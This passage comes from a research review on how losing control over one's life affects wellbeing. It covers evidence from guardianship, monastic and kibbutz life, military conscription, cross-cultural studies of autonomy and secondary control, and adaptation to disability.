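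The gap is 24 percentage points, slightly more than the real one, although guardians in this example have no effect at all.

*Supported Decision-Making* (Kennedy, 2024) presents an analysis in which Carli Friedman tried to remove this bias by adjusting for how much support people needed. The data came from interviews with about 6,000 disabled people from 2016 to 2023. People with assisted decision-making were more likely than those under full guardianship to be safe, free from abuse, respected and in touch with friends. If guardianship protects people, we would expect the opposite result for safety and abuse. People who made decisions independently were more likely than the assisted group to choose their home, job and services.

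However, "assisted" included people under limited guardianship as well as those with supporters, so the analysis cannot show what supported decision-making does. The direction of causation is also unclear. Assisted people were 1.8 times as likely to have natural support networks, such as family and friends. A judge can more easily leave someone's rights intact if she already has trustworthy people to help her, so the network may be why she has no full guardian. Friends also make abuse easier to notice.

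The evidence on work is also correlational. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* describes a study by Nord and colleagues, which found that people with guardians had lower odds of having a job as a goal in their service plan (odds ratio 0.75). If 30% of people without guardians had this goal, about 24% of people with guardians would. Among those with the goal, the type of job did not differ significantly between people with and without guardians. Guardians may discourage people from looking for work, or courts may appoint guardians more often for people who are unlikely to find it.

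Research that asks disabled people directly about their wellbeing gives less reason to expect a large effect. *The Relationship Between Personal Wellbeing, Choice and NDIS Individualised Planning and Support* reports that 62 Australians with intellectual disabilities could make everyday choices but not key life decisions, and that their wellbeing scores were generally positive. The study was about disability support plans, not guardianship, and the scores might have been higher if participants had had more control.

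### What people under guardianship report

National Core Indicators also warns that guardianship can cause feelings of helplessness, hopelessness and inadequacy, citing a 2018 report by the National Council on Disability that drew on existing research and new interviews. *Beyond Guardianship*, the council's summary of the interviews, shows that only 6 of the 46 were with people under guardianship. Some said their guardians helped with money, answered questions and stopped them making bad decisions. One said guardianship led others to underestimate their intelligence, and another had noticed no significant change.

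Twelve people who used alternatives to guardianship were more critical of it. Many disliked how little control it gives people over decisions and money, and one described being abused by staff while under guardianship. But only two of the twelve had been under guardianship. People with controlling guardians were also probably less likely to take part, because guardians had to agree to the interviews and the researchers found some participants through other participants.

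Some people may notice no change. *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* cites research by Werner and Chabany in which parents who became guardians of their adult children carried on as they always had, and the children often went along with their decisions. A daughter in such a family might not realize what she had lost until she wanted to marry or move out against her parents' wishes.

British research is also limited. The review *Mental capacity legislation in the UK* found 12 studies of the experiences of adults who lacked capacity and of their carers, and only four had the highest quality rating.

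*Applying a Bill of Rights for People Under Guardianship in Rural Areas* (Teaster and Shealy, 2023) examined every new adult guardianship in one part of Virginia over three years. No guardian reported any improvement in the person's mental or physical health, but the most common conditions were dementia and intellectual disability, which rarely improve with or without a guardian.

In 1963 the Benjamin Rose Institute in Cleveland began a five-year study of protective services for severely impaired older people. Regan and Springer cite it as evidence that legal intervention often led to confinement in an institution, which hastened death, but Berger and Piliavin disputed the findings. Most programmes of this kind used legal intervention for only 8 to 15% of clients, so deaths among all clients would be weak evidence about the effects of guardianship. Regan and Springer add that guardianship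 often benefited others more than the client, for instance by sparing social workers the guilt of leaving someone in danger.

### Evaluations of supported decision-making

National Core Indicators describes a pilot project in Virginia whose participants became more independent, made better-informed decisions and had a better quality of life. People who volunteer for such a project may be unusually ready to make decisions, and extra attention from supporters could improve anyone's life. To separate these effects from the effect of keeping legal control, researchers would need a comparison group that got the same attention from a guardian.

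Mental health care has more controlled studies, but they test a milder change, which is helping patients take part in planning their own treatment. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, reviewed 140 articles. Quality of life was better than in a control group in one study and no different in six. Six controlled studies found no difference in depression. Results were better for empowerment and for psychiatric symptoms in general. Empowerment improved more than in the control group in two of three studies, and symptoms improved significantly in eight of 13 studies, some of which had no control group. Several trials were too small or did not carry out the programme as planned, so they could have missed moderate benefits. But the quality-of-life results resemble those of the British trial of community treatment orders, where doctors'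 legal power over patients had no clear effect on quality of life.

*Interventions for improving self-direction in people with dementia* describes a controlled study of help with planning future care. Participants felt more supported in their decisions and had fewer depressive symptoms than the comparison group. They rated their quality of life higher on one questionnaire but not on another, although their relatives' ratings on the second did improve. Participants may have benefited from the comfort of planning ahead while they still could, or from getting more attention than usual.

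### Recent reforms and restored rights

American law has recently moved towards supported decision-making. Since July 2024, federal disability discrimination rules have recognised it as a change that health and social services may have to make for a disabled person. In June 2024 the Department of Justice found that Missouri's reliance on guardianship was contributing to adults with mental health disabilities being placed in nursing homes unnecessarily, and recommended supported decision-making as part of the remedy. Kennedy's account of these reforms includes no figures on how people's lives changed afterwards. Any later study would have to separate the effect of keeping one's rights from the effect of leaving a nursing home.

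People who regain their rights could provide better evidence, because researchers could compare the same person with and without a guardian. Courts in at least 16 states and Washington, DC, have ended or refused guardianship because of supported decision-making. In 2015, Cory Carlotto became the first person in Massachusetts to have a guardianship replaced in this way. But Hamre and Nord report that people rarely regain their rights, and the National Council on Disability found no national data on how often people with intellectual and developmental disabilities ask for their rights back.

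None of the studies described here measured people's mood or life satisfaction before and after a court appointed a guardian, or before and after it restored their rights. Even that comparison would not be enough, because people often get a guardian after a crisis such as a stroke and get their rights back after they have recovered or found good support. They would probably feel worse after getting a guardian and better after regaining their rights even if legal control made no difference. A fairer test would offer free legal help to a random half of the people who want their rights restored, then compare the wellbeing of everyone in both halves, including those who lost in court.

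## Constraint that people choose: monastic, military and communal life

Monks, volunteer soldiers and members of strict communes choose to give up many of the everyday decisions that prisoners and long-stay patients lose. If restriction itself lowers wellbeing, people who join these groups should be worse off than similar people who don't. If they are not, restriction must be harmful only under certain conditions.

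A Catholic monk promises poverty, chastity and obedience. He eats what the kitchen serves and sleeps, prays, works and studies at fixed hours. A military recruit cannot choose his clothes, haircut, bedtime or posting, and may go to prison if he leaves before his term ends. Members of a traditional kibbutz, an Israeli commune, chose their own friends and pastimes but shared their property and received equal incomes whatever job they did. Goffman counted monasteries and barracks as total institutions because people there work, sleep and relax under one authority. A kibbutz fits this description less well because its members vote on its rules, though many monks also elect their abbot. Monasteries and kibbutzim restrict each member's choices, but their members collectively have far more control than prisoners or soldiers do.

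### Monks and nuns

The demographer Marc Luy has studied German monasteries since 1997, using registers that record everyone who entered, left or died. His *Causes of Male Excess Mortality* (2003) compared more than 11,000 Bavarian nuns and monks with the general German population from 1890 to 1995. According to his later summary, *Langlebigkeit* (2022), the monks lived up to five years longer than other men, while the nuns lived about as long as other women. *The Health of Catholic Order Members* (2021) adds that nuns began to outlive other women only recently. Petrík's *Why monks outlive other men* reports that the research now covers about 16,600 people.

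The results also differ by education.

| Group | Survival compared with lay people of the same sex and education |
|---|---|
| Less educated monks | Better |
| Highly educated monks | About the same |
| Less educated nuns | Worse |
| Highly educated nuns | About the same |

Highly educated people usually have the most control over their lives, so they give up the most by entering a monastery. Yet these monks and nuns do not die earlier than their lay counterparts, which suggests that obedience and a fixed timetable do not shorten people's lives. Less educated monks live longer than their lay counterparts, but this probably has little to do with control. Luy attributes much of men's early mortality to smoking, and monks do not work as miners or roofers. Many nuns did exhausting jobs, such as nursing in shifts, which may explain why the less educated ones fared worse.

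Monasteries also chose whom to admit, rejecting applicants with serious illnesses and, in some periods, mild ones (Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy, 2024, *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*). The analysis includes monks who left only up to the day they left. This introduces no bias if, had they stayed, they would have died at the same rate as the monks who did, but nobody knows whether they would have. Monks died of external causes, which include accidents and suicide, about as often as other men, which gives no sign that monastic life drove them to despair or attracted unusually cautious men.

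Ellwood (2022), in *Study among Roman Catholic clergy and nuns*, describes Polish research in which clergy and nuns were both mentally healthier than the general population. This is only partly evidence about life under a rule, because parish priests run much of their own day.

*Czech and Slovak Members of Religious Institutes* (Jaksicova, Novak and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 393 people who had spent an average of 24 years in their communities, and found worse physical health than in a representative Czech sample. After adjustment for age, sex and education, their odds of having more chronic illnesses were 1.39 times as high (95% interval 1.07 to 1.81). More than half of the order members were Slovak, so differences between the two countries could explain some of the gap. Jaksicova and colleagues had expected poor results because the communist governments persecuted religious orders for decades.

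They also looked for harm from the timetable. Communities generally rise early for prayer, which suits some members better than others. Members who called themselves night owls had 1.45 times the odds of worse health compared with early risers, but the interval ran from 0.96 to 2.21, so this may be chance. Night owls who live outside monasteries also tend to be less healthy. Still, a person who willingly accepts a timetable can lose sleep because of it.

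### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, restrict their members' dress, schooling and use of technology. Two widely repeated figures for their life satisfaction contradict each other. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Amish unhappy?* (2018) quotes a survey of 52 Amish adults who averaged 4.4 on a 1-to-7 scale, just above the neutral point and below the student averages in nearly all of 31 countries. Common Dreams' *Life Satisfaction for Various Groups* (2011) reprints an earlier table in which the Amish average 5.8 in Pennsylvania and 4.9 in Illinois. The Pennsylvania figure is the same as that for the richest Americans.

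Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.4 and 5.8. If the standard deviation was 1.2 points, 52 answers would give a 95% interval around 4.4 of about 4.1 to 4.7. Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap, because the lower figure comes from a questionnaire with several items and the higher one from a single statement. Slate Star Codex's *Are The Amish Unhappy?* (2018) could not trace the higher figure to any published data and concludes that neither is reliable enough to use.

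Modesty may have lowered the overall life ratings in the survey of 52 Amish adults. They rated their romantic lives 6.1 and their health 5.7, but life as a whole only 4.4. Robert Biswas-Diener, who ran the survey, suspects that people who regard pride as a sin avoid praising their own lives. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Biswas-Diener et al. (2005)*, participants answered in writing at home, which should have reduced the pressure to impress an interviewer but not the habit of humility. The students used for comparison were also much younger than the Amish adults, who averaged 44. A better comparison would be with rural Americans of the same age and income, using questions about the previous day's feelings.

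### Kibbutz members

Kibbutz members seem to do well. *Life expectancy of kibbutz members* (Leviatan, Cohen and Jaffe-Katz, 1986) found that both men and women could expect to live longer than Israel's Jewish population as a whole, although the men had higher death rates until the age of 49. *The Israeli kibbutz as a venue for reduced disability in old age* (Walter-Ginzburg, Blumstein and Guralnik, 2004) found that lifelong members were less disabled than parents who had moved to a kibbutz in old age and similar Israelis elsewhere.

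Religious kibbutzim offer a more direct test of restriction, because they add rules about food, prayer and the Sabbath to the same communal economy. JTA's *Study concludes kibbutzniks live longer in devout environs* reports that residents of religious kibbutzim outlived those of secular ones. *Psychosocial factors among members of religious and secular kibbutzim* surveyed 437 people in five kibbutzim of each kind to look for the reason. Members of the religious kibbutzim had 1.58 times the odds (95% interval 1.02 to 2.46) of a strong sense of coherence, which is roughly the feeling that life is understandable, manageable and meaningful. Extra rules evidently need not make people worse off. But religious people may differ in many other ways, including diet and family life, and ten communities are too few to rule out local differences.

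### Volunteers and conscripts

Volunteers and conscripts in the same army live under the same discipline, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of consent because the two groups differ before they arrive. Volunteers may be keener on physical danger or have fewer prospects at home. During the Vietnam War, many Americans also volunteered only because they expected to be drafted anyway and hoped for a better posting.

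A draft lottery deals with self-selection. From December 1969, American officials drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which young men would have to serve. Men with low and high numbers were therefore alike on average. Some men with low numbers never served and some with high numbers volunteered, so researchers compare everyone by number and then scale up the difference. Suppose 30% of men with low numbers served, compared with 10% of those with high numbers, and 21% and 20% respectively later became depressed:

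effect of service = (21% − 20%) / (30% − 10%) = 5 percentage points

This is the effect on reluctant soldiers, men who served only because of their draft number. Men who would have volunteered anyway are equally common in both groups, so they cancel out. The method assumes that the number affected men only through service, though some stayed in college to avoid the draft.

In *Delayed Effects of the Military Draft on Mortality* (1986), Hearst, Newman and Hulley found that men with draft-eligible birth dates were 13% more likely to die by suicide in the years after the war. Conley and Heerwig's *The Long-Term Effects of Military Conscription on Mortality* (2012) examined later deaths and found that draft eligibility had no effect on deaths from any cause, so the harm may have faded.

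Neither result isolates the effect of losing control. The lottery decided at random who served, but service involved combat and lost years of work as well as discipline. Joshua Angrist's *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (1990) found that white veterans earned about 15% less than comparable men in the early 1980s. Poverty or memories of combat could explain suicides even if having to obey orders played no part.

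Studying peacetime conscription rules out combat as a cause. Argentina also chose conscripts by lottery, and Galiani, Rossi and Schargrodsky found in *Conscription and Crime* (2011) that service made men more likely to acquire a criminal record, even in peacetime. But service also harmed their later employment, which could itself lead to crime. A criminal record is also a poor measure of wellbeing. To isolate the effect of consent, researchers would need two lotteries for the same peacetime service, one among men who wanted to join and one among men who did not. If only the reluctant conscripts ended up worse off than the men in their lottery who were not selected, consent or something closely tied to it would be responsible.

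### Why chosen restriction might do less harm

People who consent to a way of life usually endorse its purpose, but they can do one without the other. A monk who loses his faith at 50 consented to a life he no longer endorses, while a conscript may come to believe in a war he never agreed to fight. Self-determination theory predicts that the monk will suffer more, because autonomy in the theory depends on present willingness rather than past agreement. The religious kibbutzim fit this prediction. *Religiosity Is Associated with Reduced Risk of All-Cause and Coronary Heart Disease Mortality* also fits it. That study followed Jewish men for 32 years and found the lowest death rate among the most strictly observant, despite their low social status. However, neither it nor the kibbutz study asked whether people had freely chosen their way of life, and strict observance also brings frequent gatherings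 and large families.

Shared status may also make restriction easier to bear, since everyone in a monastery wears the same clothes and eats the same food. Schmitz and colleagues tested a related idea by comparing survival between two ranks among 2,421 German monks. "Padres" have degrees and hold most of the leading positions, while "brothers" mostly work as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. Survival did not differ significantly between the ranks in any of the six birth cohorts. In the largest cohort, born from 1900 to 1919, brothers died at an average age of 75.1 and padres at 74.1. Outside monasteries, life expectancy typically differs by five to ten years between social classes.

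Padres presumably have more control over their work than brothers do, but they don't live longer. Among London civil servants, however, those with little control over their work had more heart disease. Perhaps low control is less harmful when people have secure housing, equal medical care and no money worries. But a monk's rank is only a rough guide to how much control he has.

Companionship varies between communities with similar rules. In *Community Social Characteristics and Health at Older Ages*, Bowen and Luy (2018) surveyed 1,041 order members aged 50 or over in 156 communities. People in communities with more conflict reported worse health, even after allowing for their own involvement in it. The survey took place at a single time, so sick and irritable members may have caused some of the conflict. *Contribution of social arrangements to the attainment of successful aging*, a summary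 of twenty years of kibbutz research, also attributes older members' wellbeing to social relations, work and stable roles. If companionship is what protects people, members of friendly but involuntary communities should do nearly as well as members of chosen ones.

The right to leave could help even people who never use it, because they can reconsider their decision to stay. It would help less when leaving is expensive. According to Stanford Magazine, departing kibbutz members could not take their house or their share of the communal property. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, found that fewer people left wealthy kibbutzim, where members had more to lose. A financial crisis in the late 1980s changed the cost of leaving, and it hit some kibbutzim harder than others. But comparing members' wellbeing before and after the crisis would not isolate the effect of that change, because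 the crisis also made them poorer. A better test would be to compare their wellbeing before and after a law gave departing members a pension, while life inside stayed the same.

The least flattering explanation is that unhappy people go. Suppose 100 people join a commune with an average life satisfaction of 6 out of 10, and the 30 least satisfied, who average 4, soon leave:

average of those who stay = (100 × 6 − 30 × 4) / 70 = 6.9

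Average satisfaction in a community can rise when unhappy members leave, even if nobody's life has improved. Kibbutzim also put prospective members through long trial periods, which screen out some of the unhappy before they join. The Jerusalem Institute reports that the share of kibbutz members who often considered leaving fell from 18% in 2002 to 7% in 2014. Members may have become more content, particularly as many kibbutzim had relaxed their equal-pay rules, or the discontented may already have left. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following everyone who joins, including those who later leave.

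### People born into a community, and old promises

Children born on a kibbutz or into an Amish family did not choose its rules, so they resemble conscripts more than monks. Stanford Magazine describes weaker ideological zeal among people born on kibbutzim than among the founders. The Amish ask for consent later, by baptising people as young adults, but someone who refuses may have only a basic education and no friends outside, and someone who leaves after baptism risks being shunned by family. High retention is therefore weak evidence that members stay willingly. If consent at entry were essential to wellbeing, people born into a community should be worse off than converts living under the same rules. Converts are unusually enthusiastic, though, so the fairest comparison would be between born members who seriously considered leaving and those who never felt they could.

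Another difficulty is that people may no longer want the life they chose decades ago. German monks born from 1900 to 1919 entered at an average age of about 22, so a 75-year-old was living by a decision he had made more than half a century earlier. Catholic orders require temporary vows before permanent ones, which gives newcomers time to change their minds, and soldiers can usually leave at the end of a fixed term. But an elderly monk may be legally free to go and have no savings, home or family to go to. Researchers cannot tell from his survival to 75 whether he would take the same vows again. They would have to ask him repeatedly over the years and see whether his wellbeing fell when his answer changed.

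## Accepting what cannot be changed, and differences between cultures

Prisoners, nursing home residents, and elderly monks who can no longer realistically leave their monasteries may come to terms with staying where they are. Psychologists disagree about the value of this acceptance. Some regard it as a fallback for people who have failed to change their situation. Others think it is good in itself, and that East Asians value it more than Americans do. If they are right, studies of Americans and Europeans may overestimate how much people in general need control.

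### Primary and secondary control

Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982), in *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, distinguished primary control, in which people try to change the world to fit themselves, from secondary control, in which they change themselves to fit the world. The table applies the four forms of secondary control to a care home resident who dislikes having dinner at five o'clock and can't get the time changed.

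| Form | What people do | What the resident does |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Keep their expectations low to avoid disappointment | Stops hoping for a later dinner |
| Vicarious | Identify with someone powerful | Takes pride in how well the manager runs the home |
| Illusory | Put themselves on the side of luck or fate | Thinks of herself as born lucky and leaves it to fate |
| Interpretive | Find a meaning in events that helps them accept them | Decides that an early dinner gives her a long evening to read |

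The distinction depends on the person's aim. If the resident befriends the manager to get a later dinner, she is seeking primary control. None of the four forms gives her objective control, since dinner will be at five whatever she thinks.

Rothbaum and colleagues thought researchers on learned helplessness were too quick to assume that passive people had given up. They cited a 1971 experiment by Mettee in which people failed at a task, then succeeded at a test, and then had a chance to change their correct answers. People who expected a later interview that would probably confirm their earlier failure changed more of their correct answers than people who expected no further feedback. But people who were told the interview would certainly confirm their failure left their correct answers alone, apparently because they could no longer be disappointed.

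In another experiment, Frankel and Snyder gave people unsolvable problems and then a new task. People were most passive when the new task seemed moderately difficult. If the unsolvable problems had taught them that effort was useless, they should have been most passive when it seemed extremely difficult. Frankel and Snyder thought people held back to have an excuse for failing. Rothbaum and colleagues again prefer fear of disappointment as the explanation, because the people who made little effort rated themselves poorly and did not blame their failure on a lack of effort.

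These experiments suggest that passivity can have a purpose, but not that it makes people content. The theory may also be too broad. If both striving and giving up can count as seeking control, it is hard to say what really abandoning control would look like. Rothbaum and colleagues answer that the word "control" is not crucial and that they are claiming people work at fitting in, which can be checked. The long-stay patient in Northern Ireland who refused discharge but went to church and gardened for his friends was clearly working at his life in the hospital, while a patient who sat in a chair all day may not have been.

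### A substitute for influence or a good in itself

Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz argue that primary control always comes first. Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2019) explain this by evolution, since animals must affect their surroundings to get food, shelter and mates and to protect their offspring. People should therefore try to maximise primary control throughout their lives. Secondary control helps them do so. Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2010) describe how people give up goals that have become futile or too demanding and replace them with more suitable ones. A footballer with a ruined knee, for example, might give up on a comeback and train as a coach. On this view, acceptance should help someone less if they have no other goal within reach.

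In a 2006 review, Beth Morling and Sharrilyn Evered disagreed with Heckhausen and Schulz about secondary control. Morling and Evered defined it as both adjusting something about oneself and accepting circumstances as they are, so resentful compliance would not count. According to *The control processes and subjective well-being of Chinese teachers* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2014), they argued that people have several motives for fitting in, such as closeness to others, serenity and a sense of meaning. Acceptance could then benefit people even if it never helped them influence anything. The two pairs of researchers also reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Heckhausen and Schulz's measures include abandoning a goal and protecting one's self-esteem after failure, which may not involve any sense of fitting in.

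If acceptance is mainly a substitute, it should help most when people have little influence, and some evidence supports this. *Dynamic benefits of finding the silver lining* (Pierce, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Thompson and others on men with HIV, in which secondary control seemed to protect against depression and was more helpful when primary control was low. PsyPost's *acceptance predicts satisfaction in later life* describes a comparison of older people in which primary control contributed more to satisfaction among those living in the community, and secondary control contributed more among those in residential care.

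Acceptance may not make up for what residents have lost, even if it matters more in care than outside it. Suppose residents who accept their situation average 6 out of 10 for life satisfaction and those who don't average 4, while older people in the community average 7.5 whether they are accepting or not. Acceptance would make a difference only in care, but residents who accept their situation would still be less satisfied, on average, than people in the community.

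Acceptance may also help people who have not lost much control. Pierce and colleagues surveyed 292 American adults up to five times between April 2020 and June 2022. People with more secondary control were more satisfied with their lives (r = 0.42), found more meaning in them (r = 0.54) and had fewer symptoms of depression (r = −0.41). Income and financial hardship do not explain these links, because secondary control was almost unrelated to either. But the questionnaire asked whether people agreed with statements such as "Things will all work out in the end", and those who did may have been optimistic rather than accepting.

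### The United States and Japan

Weisz, Rothbaum and Blackburn (1984), in *Standing Out and Standing In*, proposed that Americans rely more on primary control and Japanese people more on secondary control. They found five studies comparing the two countries, and in all five, Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to attribute what happened to them to outside forces. In another study, people in several countries rated 13 ways to live. Japanese participants gave their highest rating to a way of life that emphasised closeness to others and discouraged people from making the world fit their wishes. Americans rated it lower than any other national group did.

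The difference is clearer in psychotherapy. American therapists mostly try to reduce a patient's anxiety. In Morita therapy, a Japanese method, patients learn to accept anxiety as part of themselves and to work and socialise despite it. One former patient reported being completely cured even though the worries remained, because they now seemed a useful reason to prepare thoroughly for work. This patient might have shown little improvement on a symptom questionnaire but a large improvement on a question about life satisfaction.

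Weisz and colleagues thought that too much emphasis on primary control could make people lonely and selfish, and that too much acceptance could lead them to tolerate suffering they could have ended. They also warned that their article was "frankly exploratory and speculative", since most of it relied on anecdotes, ethnography and history. Both countries have also changed a great deal since 1984.

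Two Japanese psychologists, Hiroshi Azuma and Hideo Kojima, published comments on the article. Azuma pointed out that Japanese people distinguish several kinds of yielding. One shows maturity and self-control, another is resignation, and a third comes from love and empathy. Kojima suggested that Japanese people also seek to change things, but more often indirectly, for example by asking a third person to pass on advice. Weisz, Rothbaum and Blackburn accepted both points in their reply, *Swapping Recipes for Control*. It is therefore hard to infer people's aims from their actions. A child who gives in during a quarrel may want to keep the peace, but may also hope that others will support her when something more important comes up.

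In 1999, Stephen Gould argued that secondary control comes first in Asian societies. Heckhausen and Schulz (1999) rejected this in *The primacy of primary control is a human universal*. Wong and colleagues point out that few of the studies Gould reviewed measured either kind of control directly. Gould mostly inferred it from evidence that Asian cultures are collectivist. Susumu Yamaguchi later reviewed the research and found little support for the claim that East Asians use less primary control than Westerners. Sawaumi and Yamaguchi (2019), in *Control Orientations in the East and West*, also reject the idea that people in the West prefer to control their environment and people in the East prefer to control themselves.

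Wong and colleagues examined the dispute in a study of 637 secondary school teachers in mainland China. Neither kind of control was clearly more important. Different strategies predicted wellbeing depending on whether the researchers measured mood, life satisfaction or vitality. An earlier study of Chinese students, also led by Wong, gave more support to primary control. Students who had failed benefited from trying harder, getting help or reminding themselves why the goal mattered, but not from giving it up or making excuses. However, students can study harder and teachers can change their lessons, so neither study shows what helps people who can change almost nothing.

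### Choices made by mothers and classmates

The best-known evidence that individual choice matters less in some cultures comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999). They gave anagrams to about 100 children aged seven to nine in San Francisco, roughly half of them Anglo American and half from Chinese or Japanese immigrant families. One group chose which kind of anagrams to do and the colour of their pen. An experimenter told a second group that she had chosen for them, and a third group that their mothers had. The mothers had not actually chosen anything, and both of these groups got the same anagrams and pens that children in the first group had picked.

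The Anglo American children solved the most anagrams when they had chosen for themselves, and far fewer when they thought the experimenter or their mothers had chosen. The Asian American children solved the most when they thought their mothers had chosen, and the fewest when they thought the experimenter had. Both groups also spent the most free time on anagrams in the condition where they had solved the most.

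In a second experiment, older children played a computer maths game with trivial choices, such as the name of a spaceship. Anglo American children were again most motivated when they had made the choices themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their classmates had made them.

The difference between mother and experimenter matters because the Asian American children responded well to decisions by people they were close to, not to just anyone's decisions. But the first experiment had fewer than 20 children from each background in each condition, and all of them lived in one American city. A child who hears that her mother picked the puzzle may also expect her mother to ask how it went. The experiments measured motivation and performance over a short session, not the wellbeing of people whose lives are run by someone else.

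Bao and Lam followed up this work in *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), four studies of Chinese fifth-graders. Children who were not close to their mother or teacher were less motivated when that adult chose for them than when they chose for themselves. Who chose made less difference to the motivation of children who felt close to the adult. The last study measured willingness separately from choice, and found that children who acted willingly were more engaged in their schoolwork regardless of how close they were to their teachers. These results suggest that relationships explain part of the difference that Iyengar and Lepper attributed to culture, and they show that a child can act willingly without having chosen.

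### Tests of the need for autonomy across cultures

Self-determination theory predicts that autonomy, in the sense of acting willingly, benefits people everywhere. Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda's *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (2017), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, tested this in 36 samples totalling nearly 13,000 people. *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting* (2025), by Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, pooled 238 studies from 38 countries, with more than 126,000 participants. Autonomy-supportive parenting means considering a child's point of view, explaining rules and offering choices suited to the child's age, while psychologically controlling parenting means using guilt, threats or the withdrawal of love.

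| Relation | Data | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and wellbeing | 22 American samples | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.54 |
| Autonomy and wellbeing | 14 East Asian samples | 0.43 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
| Parents' support for autonomy and children's wellbeing | 46 studies | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| Parents' psychological control and children's ill-being | 171 studies | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

The gap between the American and East Asian samples could easily be chance (p = 0.26), but the test had only a 41% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.08. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that the true East Asian correlation could be anywhere from 0.14 lower than the American one to 0.04 higher. The results therefore show that autonomy is related to wellbeing in East Asia, though the relation may be somewhat weaker there.

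Correlations varied much more within each region than between the two, ranging from 0.10 to 0.71 in the American samples and from 0.14 to 0.61 in the East Asian ones. Some of this variation probably comes from the studies using different questionnaires. Most participants were young, and all the studies relied on self-reports. The East Asian samples were mainly from mainland China, with none from Korea and only two from Japan, so they provide little evidence about Japan, the country at the centre of the debate over secondary control.

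The four-country study of students mentioned earlier, by Chen and others (2015), supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues report that autonomy was related to wellbeing in that study even after allowing for competence and close relationships, and that the relation did not differ between the countries. The relation also held however much autonomy the students wanted, which is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomy benefits only people whose culture has taught them to value it. But students in different countries may have more in common with one another than farmers or factory workers in those countries do.

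Bradshaw and colleagues tested for cultural differences by comparing regions, national scores for individualism, and scores for how much each culture emphasises deference to authority. None of these reliably changed the relation between parents' support for autonomy and children's wellbeing, or between psychological control and ill-being. Both relations remained when the researchers analysed the two kinds of parenting together (r = 0.26 and 0.20).

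These results bear on some of the Japanese customs that Weisz and colleagues described. A parent might tell a visitor to take a boy away because he is unwanted, or tell a misbehaving child that the mother will suffer most. Weisz and colleagues saw this as training children to value closeness and share other people's feelings. By the definition used in the parenting research, these are threats and appeals to guilt, so they may make children unhappy even if they are normal in the culture.

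Although the evidence covers 38 countries, nearly half the studies came from North America, and Africa, South America and Oceania each had too few for a separate estimate. There was no evidence from the Middle East on how support for autonomy relates to wellbeing. About three quarters of the studies questioned people only once, so unhappy children may have provoked more controlling behaviour or judged their parents more harshly. The relation between psychological control and ill-being was not significant when outsiders, such as teachers or trained observers, rated the parents. There may have been too few such studies, or a child's mood may affect how they rate both their parents and their own wellbeing.

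### What separating autonomy from choice explains

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "autonomy" to mean different things. Critics of the theory often mean independence or individual choice, while its supporters mean willingness. In the supporters' sense, a Korean son who defers to his father out of respect can be as autonomous as an American son who moves out. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Van Petegem and others that measured willingness and independence separately and found that only willingness predicted wellbeing. In research by Chirkov and others in the United States, South Korea, Russia and Turkey, people who followed their culture's practices willingly were happier than those who did so under pressure.

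The Asian American children who worked hardest when their mothers chose for them fit this explanation, but Iyengar and Lepper did not measure how willing the children felt. Supporters of the theory cannot assume that anyone who does well without a choice was willing, because then no result could count against the theory. Bao and Lam's last study is useful because they measured willingness directly.

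Some differences remain after this distinction. Being told that their mothers had chosen for them discouraged the Anglo American children and encouraged the Asian American ones, so the same arrangement can feel supportive to one person and intrusive to another. People who identify with whoever decides for them may lose less when they give up individual choice. But the Asian American children did worst when a stranger had chosen, so these results don't imply that East Asians would be content to let anyone decide for them.

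People may also differ in whether they feel powerful alone or in a group. Yamaguchi, Gelfand and colleagues (2005), in *The Cultural Psychology of Control*, found that Japanese participants were more optimistic about getting a good outcome in a group than alone, while American men tended to be more optimistic alone. Someone whose sense of control comes mainly from a family, firm or village might cope well with having few personal choices, but suffer more if the group could no longer run its own affairs. Questionnaires that measure only how free she feels in her own life could miss that loss.

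## Recovered contentment and lowered expectations

People who accept a loss may eventually rate their lives as highly as they did before it. If most people recovered this way after losing control over their lives, the harm might last a year or two rather than a lifetime. But people can also give a higher rating because they have come to expect less, and philosophers disagree about whether being content for that reason makes their lives go well.

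### Life satisfaction after disability

Disability often takes away much of people's control over their daily lives. Panel surveys collect answers from the same people year after year, so they show how satisfied people were before they became disabled. Researchers seldom have this information about prisoners.

*Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) points out that the paralysed accident victims in Brickman's 1978 study of lottery winners were less satisfied than the comparison group. Many writers nevertheless cite that study as evidence that people recover completely. Oswald and Powdthavee studied British people who became too disabled to work and who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. Among 61 people with at least five years of answers, the average was about 4.8 in the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later.

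share of the loss regained = (4.1 − 3.7) / (4.8 − 3.7) = 36%

The main analysis covers more people and compares each person's satisfaction in different years. In this analysis, people who had been disabled for three years regained about half of the satisfaction they had lost if the disability was moderate, and about a third if they could no longer do at least one everyday task, such as dressing or climbing stairs.

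The psychologist Richard Lucas studied the same surveys and found essentially no recovery. Oswald and Powdthavee also found none when they used a method that compares different people as well as the same person over time. That method can miss recovery if people with long-standing disabilities were less satisfied before they became disabled.

Household surveys can also lose people who die or move into hospital, which would leave a more contented group behind. Oswald and Powdthavee found that neither becoming disabled nor being dissatisfied made people significantly more likely to drop out the following year. However, their estimate of how much contentment people regained after severe disability rose to more than 60% when they included only people who stayed in the survey throughout.

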